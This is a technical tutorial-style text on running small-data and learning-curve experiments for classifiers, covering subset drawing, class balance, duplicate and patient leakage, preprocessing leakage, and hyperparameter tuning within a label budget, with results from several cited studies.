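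*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) measures this kind of leakage by splitting the 3,064 slices both ways and comparing the scores. It warns that the difference isn't purely an effect of patient overlap, because the two splits also put different images in the training and test sets. It therefore adds an experiment that keeps the test set fixed and changes only which patients the training images come from.

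### Drawing the subsets

In the running example, the pool has 5,000 images in each of ten classes. Drawing the subsets takes a few lines of Python:

```
for draw in range(10):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(draw)
    order = {c: rng.permutation(pool[c]) for c in classes}
    for k in [50, 160, 500, 1600, 5000]:
        subset = np.concatenate([order[c][:k] for c in classes])
        train_and_score(subset, seed=draw)
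```

For each draw, the code shuffles the images in every class once and takes the first `k` from each class. The subsets are therefore nested, with all 500 images included in the 1,600 and all 1,600 in the 5,000. If the data were grouped by patient, the code would shuffle patients instead of images.

Nesting imitates what happens when somebody buys more labels, since they keep the ones they have. It can also make comparisons between sizes more precise. If $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$ are the measured errors at two sizes, then

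$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat e_1 - \hat e_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat e_1) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat e_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat e_1, \hat e_2)$$

and sharing examples tends to make the covariance positive. The gain depends on how much the sets share. Yan and colleagues increased the training set by about 9% at a time, so neighbouring sets had over 90% of the larger one in common. With tenfold steps the shared part is only 10%, and nesting probably helps little.

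If the first 500 images in a nested draw are unusually good, they are also in every larger set, so the whole curve may look better than it should. With independent subsets, the luck of one draw doesn't carry over to the others, which suits standard curve fitting. I would still nest the subsets, because using several shuffles deals with most of the problem, provided that the analysis treats each shuffle as one curve and doesn't count its five points as five independent results.

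Small sizes need more draws than large ones. Hoiem and colleagues model the variance of the measured error between training runs as

$$\sigma^2(n) = \sigma_0^2 + \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ comes from random starting weights and optimisation, and $\hat\sigma^2/n$ from the choice of training examples. They checked this form on CIFAR-100. The part due to the choice of examples is ten times larger at 500 images than at 5,000. Fortunately, ten runs on 500 images take about as much computing as one run on 5,000, if the number of passes through the data is the same.

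*Births are difficult to predict* (2026), which forecasts births from population registers, used 30 random subsets at most sizes but only one each at two million and three million people. Little research exists on how many subsets to use at each size. Didyk, Yarish and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies and impact of learning curve estimation for CNN-based image classification*, noted that nobody had studied how to choose the sizes and how often to repeat each one, and tested some strategies for saving training time. For the running example, ten subsets of 500 and three of 16,000 seem sensible.

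Random subsets drawn from the same pool also overlap more as they get larger. With a pool of 50,000 images, two subsets of 500 share about five images, two subsets of 16,000 share about 5,000, and a subset of 50,000 is the whole pool. The spread in scores between draws of 16,000 therefore understates how much the score would vary with fresh data.

### Keeping the natural class shares

The code above takes the same number of images from each class. The alternative is to keep the proportions in which the classes occur. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready*, using galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope. They set four binary classification tasks, such as telling spiral galaxies from non-spiral ones. A pre-trained network turned each image into 384 numbers, and a small classifier learned to predict the class from those numbers.

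For each task, they set aside 20% of the galaxies as a fixed test set of at least 10,000. They then trained classifiers with three seeds on label budgets of 1%, 5%, 10% or 100% of the remaining galaxies, using 80% of each budget for training and 20% for choosing the best saved version of the classifier. The 1% budget was 405 to 873 labels, depending on the task, and the result shows what someone with that many labels in total could achieve.

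Xie and colleagues scored the classifiers by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of items assigned to the class that belong there and recall $R$ is the share of the class's items that the classifier finds. On three tasks, cutting the labels a hundredfold lowered macro-F1 by nine or ten points, for example from 0.931 to 0.831 for distinguishing smooth from featured galaxies.

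The classifier failed on the spiral task. Trained with 1% of the labels, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.484, slightly below the 0.492 from calling every galaxy a spiral. Only 314 of the 10,108 test galaxies were non-spiral, so calling them all spirals gives an F1 of 0.984 for spirals and 0 for non-spirals.

The natural class shares are part of the reason. With only 3% non-spirals, the 405 labels included about ten non-spirals for training and two or three for validation, far too few to choose between saved versions of a classifier. But the class shares can't be the whole reason, because macro-F1 was still only 0.496 with all the labels, when the training set had about 1,000 non-spirals.

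An advantage of keeping the classes in their natural proportions is that the size of a subset equals the number of labels needed to build it. A balanced set of 405 galaxies would have had about 200 non-spirals, and finding that many by labelling galaxies at random would take about 6,500 labels. A balanced subset can therefore require far more labels than it contains, unless there is an easier way to find the rare class.

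Even when the subsets are meant to keep the natural class proportions, it's better to fix those proportions in every subset than to leave them to chance. Yan and colleagues didn't fix them, and some of their classifiers couldn't train on small subsets that happened to contain a single class. If 5% of the examples belong to the rarer class, a random subset of 16 has a 44% chance of containing none of them.

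### Taking equal numbers from each class

In *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification*, Angelakis (2026) took 50 training images per class from each of ten medical datasets, giving training sets of 100 to 550 images. The study compared six networks, each with fewer than 260,000 weights and trained from random initial values. Four were versions of ZACH-ViT, which cuts an image into patches and ignores their positions, and the other two were small versions of existing designs.

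For each dataset, Angelakis drew five subsets with five seeds and gave all six networks the same images in the same order. This makes the comparison fairer, because a lucky draw helps them all. The seed also set the starting weights, so it's unclear how much of the spread across the five runs came from the images and how much from the weights.

Training lasted 47 epochs, or passes through the training set. Angelakis scored the version that did best on the validation set in the first 23 epochs and the best from all 47, then trained every network once on each full dataset. The average macro-F1 over the ten datasets, in percent, was:

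| Network | 50 per class, 23 epochs | 50 per class, 47 epochs | Full data, 47 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-Linear | 52.2 | 57.8 | 70.5 |
| ZACH-EuclideanProto | 52.1 | 57.2 | 72.9 |
| hZACH-Spherical | 50.3 | 56.6 | 72.4 |
| hZACH-Poincare | 47.0 | 53.6 | 70.0 |
| Compact-TransMIL | 53.3 | 57.5 | 73.9 |
| Patch-ABMIL | 43.8 | 48.4 | 64.0 |

Compact-TransMIL led after 23 epochs and ZACH-Linear led after 47. On the full data, Compact-TransMIL led again and ZACH-Linear came fourth, but that ranking comes from only one run per dataset. ZACH-Linear's lead after 47 epochs was 0.2 points, and the leader varied between seeds. With the final weights instead of the best saved ones, Compact-TransMIL led by about a point, so there is no clear winner at 50 images per class.

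The last column, for the full datasets, also differs from the others in more than the number of images. The full datasets have their natural class shares, and the networks trained on them took many more steps because Angelakis fixed the number of epochs. With 16 images per step, 47 epochs take about 330 steps on 100 images of lymph-node tissue and about 770,000 on the full 262,144. Angelakis says the contrast isn't a pure test of the amount of data.

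On skin lesions, ZACH-Linear found 34% of melanomas after training on 50 images per class but only 9% after training on the full set. Ordinary moles dominate the full set, so a network trained on it can do well by rarely predicting melanoma. Using equal numbers of images per class may have removed that bias, though the number of training steps and the sample size also changed. The lower detection rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more data made the network worse at recognising melanoma.

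Another difference from the Euclid test is that Angelakis kept the validation sets at full size. For the lymph-node images, the procedure trained on 100 labels and used 32,768 more to choose the best version. Someone with only 100 labels could not do that, so the scores probably somewhat overestimate what 100 labels can achieve. The comparison between the six networks is less affected, because they all had the same extra labels.

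Use of equal class shares is suited to comparing methods on classes that matter equally, and natural shares to estimating how a classifier will do in use. Either way, the shares should stay the same at every training size. A balanced learning curve therefore has to stop when the rarest class runs out. The spiral task has 1,257 non-spirals outside the test set, so a balanced training set can contain at most 2,514 galaxies from the pool of 40,430.

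### Random or hand-picked examples

The expected error $\mathrm{Err}_n(F)$ is an average over random training sets, so estimating it requires drawing the training subsets at random. The error after training on a hand-picked subset can be very different from this average, because individual predictions can depend on a few training images. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to learn which training images each prediction depended on. For about half the test images, they could make the network's answer wrong by removing fewer than 200 well-chosen images from the 50,000 in the training set.

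Hand-picking can still be worth testing, to see whether an expert can choose 500 images that train a network better than a random 500 would. But the choice is then part of the learning procedure and needs to be repeated, ideally with different experts. It also has to stay within the labelling budget, and picking the 500 clearest images out of 50,000 labelled ones uses 50,000 labels.

Labelling can also affect which examples are selected. Xie and colleagues took their labels from the predictions of another network, which was trained on volunteers' answers, and kept only galaxies for which it predicted that more than 80% of volunteers would agree. This left about a quarter of the collection for the task of telling smooth galaxies from featured ones. They filtered the test set in the same way, so the scores measure agreement with the labelling network on clear cases and would probably be lower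 on all galaxies.

### Fitting the preprocessing on the subset

Preprocessing often uses constants estimated from data, such as the mean and standard deviation used to standardise a column. If these come from all 50,000 examples, a classifier trained on 500 of them has also used information from the other 49,500.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Yan and colleagues see no harm in it when somebody has all the data and trains on small subsets only to save time in choosing a method. They rule it out for estimating how much data a task needs, because the other examples wouldn't exist. They built their database both ways and found that 12.5% of the curves differed significantly at one or more sizes when columns were standardised, against 1.7% when the only preprocessing was filling in missing values.

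But the differences are usually small. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets. Fitting a scaler on the test rows as well as the training rows had no measurable effect on AUROC on average, and changed it by only 0.005 even when the dataset had 50 rows. This doesn't contradict Yan and colleagues, since a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

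When methods score about the same, a small change in accuracy can alter their ranking. In *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026), fitting the preprocessing on all rows changed mean accuracy by less than 0.006, but that was enough to change which method ranked first.

Preprocessing that uses the labels is riskier than preprocessing that doesn't. Roth tested target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average label of the rows in it. Computing those averages on all rows, including test rows, raised AUROC by 0.021. Selecting columns by how well a model performs with them, again using all rows, raised it by 0.018 on datasets with many columns relative to the number of rows. Datasets usually have this shape after a tenfold cut, because the cut removes only rows.

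### Changing the size and the source separately

Suppose a network trained on 50,000 scans from ten hospitals is 90% accurate, and one trained on 500 scans from a single hospital is 65% accurate. The 25-point gap could come from having fewer scans or from having only one hospital's scanner and patients. Training on 500 scans drawn from all ten hospitals would separate the two effects. If that network reaches 80%, the smaller number of scans accounts for 10 points and the single hospital for the other 15.

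The same mistake can happen by accident. The first 500 rows of a file may all come from one month or one clinic, so a subset should never be taken from the top of the file.

It helps to have two fixed test sets, one from the same sources as the training pool and one from a source that the pool leaves out. Scoring every trained network on both gives two learning curves. If the curves run in parallel, more data of the same kind helps equally on both test sets. If the curve for the new source flattens early, more data from the old sources won't help much on the new one.

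Even a careful test of distribution shift can change two things at once. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) study networks that identify malware families from images of the program files, in which each byte becomes a grey pixel. On one collection, MOTIF, they trained a network on programs that appeared up to January 2020 and tested it on later ones. The network was 20.6% accurate with this split and 45.4% accurate with random splits that had the same number of training and test programs in each family.

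Size and class shares were the same in the random splits and the split by date, so neither explains the 25-point gap between them. But about 18% of the test images in the random splits had a near-duplicate in the training set, compared with 2.3% in the split by date. Larson and Leach conclude that the gap reflects both newer software and the loss of near-duplicates. In a separate experiment on MOTIF, removing near-duplicates lowered the score by about 10 points, so newer software probably explains much of the gap.

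### Finding near-duplicates

The simplest search for duplicates compares hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, but different files can produce the same image, for instance when two phone apps differ only in a signing certificate. Files with repeated hashes were removed from MalNet-Tiny, a malware collection, yet Larson and Leach found that 14.9% of its test images matched a training image pixel for pixel. It's therefore better to hash the network's input than the original file.

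To find altered copies, Larson and Leach used a perceptual hash, a 64-bit code that stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly. They treated two images as near-duplicates if their codes differed in at most four bits. They checked this threshold by counting matched pairs with different labels. On five of seven collections, these were at most 0.15% of pairs, so false matches were rare there.

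Barz and Denzler compared images using features from a small network trained on CIFAR. For each test image they found the nearest training image, then checked the pairs by eye, starting with the closest, until 20 pairs in a row were clearly different. Their count of duplicates includes versions of the same photograph with different cropping or colours, and different photographs that can be told apart only at a second glance.

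In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) used CLIP, a pre-trained image network, and a fixed similarity threshold to identify copies instead of having a person judge them. In a trial with known copies, this method found every unaltered copy with almost no false alarms, but only 16% of copies that had been flipped, cropped, recoloured or otherwise changed, so automatic counts like these are best read as minimums. For a few thousand test images, it is probably worth spending an afternoon looking at the closest pairs.

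No search of this kind will find two quite different slices of the same brain. That takes patient records.

Duplicates should be removed from the training pool so that the test set stays the same. Ramos and colleagues also recommend this, with removal from the test set as the fallback. Angelakis found identical skin images in the training, validation and test sets of one collection and removed the overlapping images from the training and validation sets.

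### What duplicates do to a score

Barz and Denzler found that 891 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, misclassified 2.9% of those 891 images, against 26.1% of the whole test set. The error on the other 9,109 images follows:

$$\frac{0.261 \times 10{,}000 - 0.029 \times 891}{9{,}109} \approx 28.4\%$$

So the duplicates lowered the reported error by 2.3 points.

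On ciFAIR-100, where new images replace the duplicates, the same network's error was 29.2%. Its error on the new images must therefore have been between 35% and 40%, well above the 28.4% on the images that stayed. Barz and Denzler took care to choose replacements of the same kind, but each one had to look unlike its nearest neighbours in the existing data, which may have favoured unusual images. I think 28.4% is the better estimate of the error without leakage.

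Duplicates can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 images in ImageNet's validation set that also appear in its training set, and 778 of these have a different label there. A standard network got only 29% of the 778 right, compared with 80% of the whole validation set, but it got all 11 images with matching labels right. It had apparently memorised the training labels in both cases.

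### Losing leakage when the training set shrinks

Randomly shrinking the training set also removes copies of test images. If each of the 891 duplicated CIFAR-100 test images has one copy among the 50,000 training images, about 89 still have one after a cut to 5,000, and about 9 after a cut to 500. Part of the measured fall in accuracy then comes from this reduced leakage between the training and test sets.

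Let $p$ be the share of test images with a copy in the full pool, and $f$ the fraction of the pool that remains. With error $c$ on test images without a copy and $d$ on those with one, the measured error is

$$(1 - pf)\,c + pf\,d$$

Suppose that with 5,000 images, the error without leakage is 50%, and the error on copied images is still 2.9%. The measured error is then 49.6%, which is 23.5 points higher than the 26.1% measured with the full set. Without leakage, the rise would have been 21.6 points, so the duplicates account for nearly two points of the apparent effect of having less data.

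The distortion can be much greater in a dataset with more duplicates. It also differs between networks, because a network that memorises well gains more from duplicates in the full set. Its performance will therefore seem to drop more when the training set shrinks.

The calculation assumes a single copy of each image. If a test slice has ten slices from the same patient in the training pool, randomly cutting the pool to a tenth of its size keeps at least one of them 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Patient overlap therefore usually remains after the cut and can inflate small-data scores too. Cleaning the pool before drawing any subsets fixes both problems.

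### Separating leakage from size

Removing duplicates makes the training set smaller. If accuracy then falls, the cause might be the loss of training images rather than the removal of leakage.

Larson and Leach searched ten collections of malware images for near-duplicates. They retrained networks on seven of the collections, first with a random split and then with only one image from each group of near-duplicates. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the seven. But one of these five, MaleVis, lost 58% of its images when the near-duplicates were removed, which may explain part of its drop.

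Their first control was a training set of the same size drawn at random from everything outside the clean test set. This control was inconclusive because the random set included copies of test images and had fewer distinct images than the cleaned set.

They then kept the clean test set, removed every training image that copied a test image, and put all the other duplicates back. This training set had between 1.2 and 2.3 times as many images as the cleaned one but no more distinct images. The accuracies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, were:

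| Collection | Random split | One image per group | Other duplicates put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaleVis | 96.4% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Virus-MNIST | 92.3% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| AndroDex | 96.3% | 92.6% | 93.9% |
| MOTIF | 63.4% | 52.4% | 52.2% |

Putting the duplicates back hardly changed the results, so the drop came from removing copies of test images. Larson and Leach also compared training sets with the same number of images. Those with duplicates were never significantly better, and on three collections they were two to five points worse. A small-data test should therefore measure training set size by the number of distinct images.

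The random and cleaned test sets also differ in their mix of families, which could explain some of the fall in accuracy. To check, Larson and Leach compared how accurately the networks trained on random splits classified test images with and without a copy in the training set, adjusting for family. On these five collections, accuracy was between 5 and 33 points lower for images without a copy.

The number of duplicates alone doesn't predict how much they inflate accuracy. About a third of the test images in Malimg, another of the seven collections, had a near-duplicate in the training set, but accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.1% without them, evidently because most of those images were easy to classify anyway.

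### Which leaks matter most at small sizes

Roth's study covers more kinds of leakage. For each dataset, it runs a correct cross-validation and one with a single deliberate mistake, and compares the AUROCs. To see how the effect depends on size, Roth repeated some of the mistakes on subsets of 50 to 10,000 rows. The average rise in AUROC was:

| Rows | Oversampling | Best of 10 seeds by test score | Best of 10 settings by test score | Scaling on all rows |
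|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.247 | 0.137 | 0.115 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.177 | 0.084 | 0.068 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.079 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.001 |
| 2,000 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | not measured | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.000 |

The 10,000-row results come from a smaller group of large datasets. Oversampling here means copying rows of the rarer class to balance the classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same row can end up in both the training and test sets. With 50 rows, this raised AUROC by about a quarter, enough to make a useless classifier look decent. Splitting first and then copying only training rows avoids the problem.

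Part of the gain from choosing the best of ten settings is real, because the comparison is with a setting picked at random and some settings are better than others. Roth attributes the gain that remains on large datasets to these differences. That explanation doesn't apply to choosing the best seed, whose effect nearly disappears by 5,000 rows.

In another experiment, Roth put copies of test rows into the training set. All six kinds of classifier did better on the test set. Unrestricted decision trees improved most, and naive Bayes, a simple method that can't fit individual rows closely, improved least.

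None of the six classifiers was a neural network, and none of the data were images or text, so the numbers in the table don't apply directly here. Neural networks can fit even random labels, which suggests that copied rows would help them more than they help naive Bayes. The malware and CIFAR-100 results also suggest this.

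## Training and tuning within the label budget

A network needs new settings when its training set shrinks. Reusing the settings from a run on 50,000 images can easily lower the score at 500 images by ten points, so that score partly measures how poorly the settings fit.

In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) trained the running example's network on 500 images with a grid of learning rates and weight decays. A learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which are common choices for large datasets, gave about 46% accuracy. The best combination gave about 58%. These are test-set scores, so picking the highest slightly overstates the accuracy, but that can't explain the 12-point difference.

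In plain gradient descent, each update changes a weight $w$ as follows:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha\lambda)\,w - \alpha\,g$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $g$ is the slope of the training loss with respect to that weight on the current batch of images. The factor $1-\alpha\lambda$ shrinks the weight slightly at each step, so the weight stays large only if updates from the training images keep counteracting the shrinkage. Many different sets of weights can fit 500 labels, and stronger shrinkage favours sets with small weights. This is the usual explanation for why small datasets need more weight decay.

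The shrinkage depends on $\alpha$ times $\lambda$, so it makes sense to tune the two together. In the grid, higher learning rates did best with lower weight decays. The best combinations were close to others at which training diverged, so that the weights grew uncontrollably and the network learned nothing.

### What tuning was worth on five datasets

Brigato and colleagues then measured the value of tuning in their 2022 benchmark. Besides the 500 ciFAIR-10 photographs, the benchmark has 560 images of skin lesions with seven diagnoses, 500 satellite images of ten types of land, 600 images of medieval handwriting in twelve scripts, and 5,994 photographs of 200 bird species. They compared a plain classifier with ten specialised methods published between 2017 and 2021. Four of these change the network and five change the training objective. The tenth, Distilling Visual Priors, first trains a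 network on the same images without their labels.

For each method, a search program tried 250 settings on the ciFAIR-10 and satellite images and 100 on the others, stopping poor ones early. Brigato and colleagues ran three searches per dataset, with a different training set each time except for the birds, where only the division into training and validation images changed. Each score is again the mean of 30 networks, ten for each winning setting. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on each class, in percent:

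| Method | Objects | Birds | Skin | Satellite | Script | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, default settings | 46.5 | 53.2 | 57.3 | 83.5 | 48.1 | 57.7 |
| Plain classifier, tuned | 55.2 | 70.8 | 64.5 | 90.6 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Harmonic Networks | 58.0 | 73.1 | 69.7 | 92.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Orthogonal low-rank embedding | 55.2 | 66.6 | 62.8 | 90.3 | 74.3 | 69.8 |
| Distilling Visual Priors | 57.8 | 70.8 | 62.4 | 89.0 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
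| T-vMF similarity | 56.8 | 68.2 | 64.6 | 88.5 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| Cosine loss plus standard loss | 52.8 | 70.4 | 63.2 | 89.7 | 70.6 | 69.3 |
| Dual Selective Kernel Networks | 53.8 | 69.8 | 63.4 | 91.1 | 65.4 | 68.7 |
| Cosine loss | 52.4 | 66.9 | 62.4 | 88.5 | 68.9 | 67.8 |
| Full convolution | 54.6 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 89.5 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| Deep Hybrid Networks | 53.8 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 88.8 | 63.8 | 64.8 |
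| Gradient penalty | 51.9 | 51.9 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| Auxiliary learning | 51.8 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 80.9 | 60.2 | 59.7 |

Tuning raised the plain classifier's average by 12.5 points, moving it from last place with default settings to second. Switching from the tuned classifier to Harmonic Networks, the only clear winner, added less than a third as much.

These are the settings that one of the three searches found for the plain classifier on each dataset:

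| Dataset | Batch size | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10 | 0.0046 | 0.0053 |
| Birds | 8 | 0.0024 | 0.0022 |
| Skin | 8 | 0.0007 | 0.042 |
| Satellite | 25 | 0.0048 | 0.063 |
| Script | 8 | 0.0018 | 0.018 |

The learning rates are 20 to 150 times smaller than the default of 0.1, and the weight decays are 20 to 600 times larger than the default of 0.0001. These values are good starting points for a search, but copying them without searching would repeat the original mistake. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a network on 40 photographs of cats and 40 of trucks. A weight decay of 0.01, which is within the table's range, made the network worse at classifying new photographs than no weight decay.

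### How untuned baselines flatter new methods

Poor settings are especially misleading when researchers tune their own method but leave the baseline (the ordinary method they compare it against) at the defaults. The cosine loss scores the direction of a network's output vector and ignores its length. The paper that introduced it reported 67.6% on the birds, against 51.9% for a plain classifier. Brigato and colleagues got nearly the same result for the cosine loss, 66.9%, but their plain classifier did better, at 70.8%.

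The original comparison used a tuned learning rate for both methods but kept the weight decay at a small constant. On ciFAIR-10, Brigato and colleagues tried eight weight decays and found that the cosine loss did better than the plain classifier at six of them. The plain classifier did well only when they tuned both the learning rate and the weight decay.

Results for auxiliary learning, which trains a second network to generate extra tasks, changed in a similar way. Its paper reported 44.5% on the bird dataset, against 37.2% for a plain classifier. When both were tuned and used the same architecture, auxiliary learning reached 56.0% and the plain classifier 65.8%.

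### Later checks on the benchmark

The benchmark's ranking is now mostly of historical interest because its newest methods date from 2021. The ranking also depended a good deal on the training draw and the search. In 2021, Brigato and colleagues used one training set and one search per dataset. On the five datasets that both studies used, Harmonic Networks led the plain classifier by an average of only 0.7 points in 2021, compared with 3.8 in 2022. On ciFAIR-10, the plain classifier came first in 2021, with 58.2%. A single search on a single draw is therefore weak evidence about which of two good methods is better.

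The size of the validation set is another weakness. Brigato and Mougiakakou (2024), in *Twin*, returned to four of the five datasets, leaving out ciFAIR-10, and compared three ways of choosing the learning rate and weight decay. One was the usual validation set. Another was the test set itself, which is cheating but gives a rough upper limit. The third was their own method, Twin, which needs no validation set. The average accuracies were:

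| Network | Validation set | Twin | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 69.2% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-50 (medium) | 74.0% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 (large) | 73.7% | 75.6% | 75.9% |

Models tuned on a small validation set scored 2 to 3.5 points lower than models tuned on the test set. This loss is far smaller than the 12.5 points lost without tuning. The ResNet-50 comparison is a little rough because its validation figure comes from the 2022 benchmark, while the other two come from new runs.

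Twin trains a network on all the labelled images for each hyperparameter combination in a grid. If any networks exceed 99% training accuracy, it picks the one with the smallest weights among them. Otherwise it picks the network with the lowest training loss. The idea is that, among networks that fit the training set, the one with the smallest weights will probably generalise best.

Across 37 combinations of dataset and network, Twin's choice was on average 1.3 points from the test-set choice. Twin is sensitive to its threshold, since raising it from 99% to 100% increased the difference to 3.9 points, and the evidence for 99% comes from the same 37 combinations as the main result. Twin also chooses only the learning rate and weight decay. It seems worth trying alongside validation, but not yet as a replacement.

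### Labels hidden in the validation set

A careful search for good settings can also exceed the label budget, for example when a classifier trains on 32 labelled texts but its designer picks the settings on a validation set of 5,000. Someone with 5,032 labels would probably do better to train on most of them.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that much of the work on few-shot learning with language models tuned its methods using labelled examples beyond the stated few. They called this tuned few-shot learning, and reserved the term "true few-shot learning" for procedures that make every choice using only the few labelled examples. They thought a tuned method should be compared with methods that train on the same total number of labels.

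They then tested whether true few-shot selection works, using two criteria. Cross-validation predicts each label from all the other examples. With one example per fold, its score is

$$\mathrm{CV} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p\left(y_k \mid x_k,\ \text{all other examples}\right)$$

Minimum description length puts the examples in order and predicts each label only from the ones before it:

$$\mathrm{MDL} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log_2 p\left(y_k \mid x_k,\ \text{examples } 1 \text{ to } k-1\right)$$

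The sum is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the inputs and the same learning procedure. Better predictions make the message shorter. Lower is better for both criteria. Cross-validation measures the procedure's performance after training on nearly all the examples, while description length also counts its performance after training on very few.

Perez and colleagues first used the criteria to choose prompts, the text that a language model receives along with the labelled examples. They tested nine models, with between 82 million and 175 billion weights, on 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace. Each model had to complete a fact after seeing five examples, and each kind of fact had about 12 candidate prompts.

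On average, the chosen prompts were slightly better than random ones, but five to seven points worse than the best. For GPT-3, the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess. For most of the models, the prompt selected by cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. Using 40 examples instead of five made no consistent difference.

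The result for hyperparameters was worse. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a set of eight language tasks, adjusts a language model's weights using 32 labelled examples. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of two settings, the number of updates before stopping and the share of words hidden during training:

| How the settings were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best of 16, using the large evaluation set | 77.2 |
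| Average of all 16 | 73.9 |
| Description length | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Worst of 16 | 69.4 |

Choosing at random would have worked at least as well as either criterion. ADAPET's published score was 77.3, compared with 76.8 and 74.1 for two earlier methods. When its settings were chosen using only the 32 examples, it scored below both, so its apparent improvement depended on labels outside the budget.

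In a preliminary test on larger training sets, cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 examples to beat the average setting on two tasks, and on a third it did not beat it even with 9,000. Perez and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they retrained the model after choosing its settings, and such retraining often gives variable results.

These findings seem to conflict with the image benchmark, where a validation set of about 200 images was enough to gain 12.5 points, probably because the differences between settings were larger there. At 55% accuracy, the score on 200 images has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it can easily show that a setting is 12 points worse, but not that it is two points worse. ADAPET's 16 combinations were all fairly sensible, so tuning meant detecting gains of about three points over the average with 32 examples. A few hundred labels are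 therefore enough to reject terrible settings, but not to reliably identify the best of several good ones.

### Using fixed settings instead of choosing

When good settings are hard to tell apart, a researcher can combine several instead of choosing one. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied to Perez and colleagues with a method called PET. It turns each text into a fill-in-the-blank question, such as a film review followed by a gap where "great" or "terrible" could go, and trains a language model to fill the gap. The user writes several wordings of the question instead of searching for the best one. PET trains a model on each wording, uses the models together to label unlabelled texts, and trains a final classifier on those newly labelled texts.

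Schick and Schütze tested PET on three text collections with 10 or 100 labels, five training sets of each size, and 23 wordings per task. With fixed settings and no validation set, the final classifier beat even the best single wording. Four wordings did nearly as well as all 23. They also applied PET to 11 practical tasks with 50 labels each. On a scale from 0 to 100, PET averaged 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans.

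Of the settings tested, the learning rate mattered most, but the same two values, 0.00001 and 0.00005, did best on all three collections. Those were already the usual values for this type of model. A default can therefore work well when it comes from similar models and similarly small datasets. It still carries information from other people's labels, so a report should say where the default came from. Perez and colleagues rule out settings tuned on the same benchmark, which seems a reasonable limit.

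PET also needs unlabelled texts. In the 11 practical tasks these were the test texts themselves, without their labels, as the benchmark's rules allowed.

### One validation split or five

For someone who does need to choose, the next decision is how to divide the labelled examples. *FewNLU* (2021), an evaluation framework for few-shot language tasks, splits them at random several times and combines the results. The best direct test on images is by Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, who compared three procedures:

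- a fixed split, which trains on 80% of the images and scores every setting on the same 20%;
- reshuffled splits, which draw a new 80/20 split for each setting;
- five-fold cross-validation of each setting.

The tasks were to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and malignant or premalignant growths in photographs of skin. Buturović used 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 images, with five subsets of each size and five seeds per subset. In each search, he tried 50 settings on a pre-trained network, then retrained it with the best setting on all the images. The main measure was the absolute difference between the best setting's validation AUROC and the retrained network's test AUROC.

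With ResNet-18, cross-validation changed the results as follows, compared with a fixed split:

| Images | Chest: gap | Chest: test AUROC | Skin: gap | Skin: test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.116 | +0.051 | −0.109 | +0.007 |
| 300 | −0.030 | +0.012 | −0.041 | +0.005 |
| 1,000 | −0.018 | +0.005 | −0.023 | +0.001 |
| 3,000 | −0.012 | +0.002 | −0.017 | +0.003 |

At 100 images, the validation score predicted the test score much better under cross-validation than with a fixed validation set. A fixed set of 20 chest images has only about five cases of pneumonia, so the best of 50 settings may have scored highest by chance.

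Cross-validation usually improved the final network very little. The exception was with 100 chest images, where test AUROC rose by 0.051 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.088). In a more cautious analysis, which treated only the five subsets as independent results, the interval included zero. The gain was under 0.01 on skin images, and on either task with 1,000 images or more. The main benefit of cross-validation is therefore a rough estimate of how good the network is before using the test set.

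Reshuffling generally did worse than a fixed split, which had a smaller average gap in 11 of 12 comparisons, including four with a different type of network. This is probably because reshuffling gives each setting its own validation images, so a setting may score best because its images were easy, whereas easy images in a fixed split help all the settings alike.

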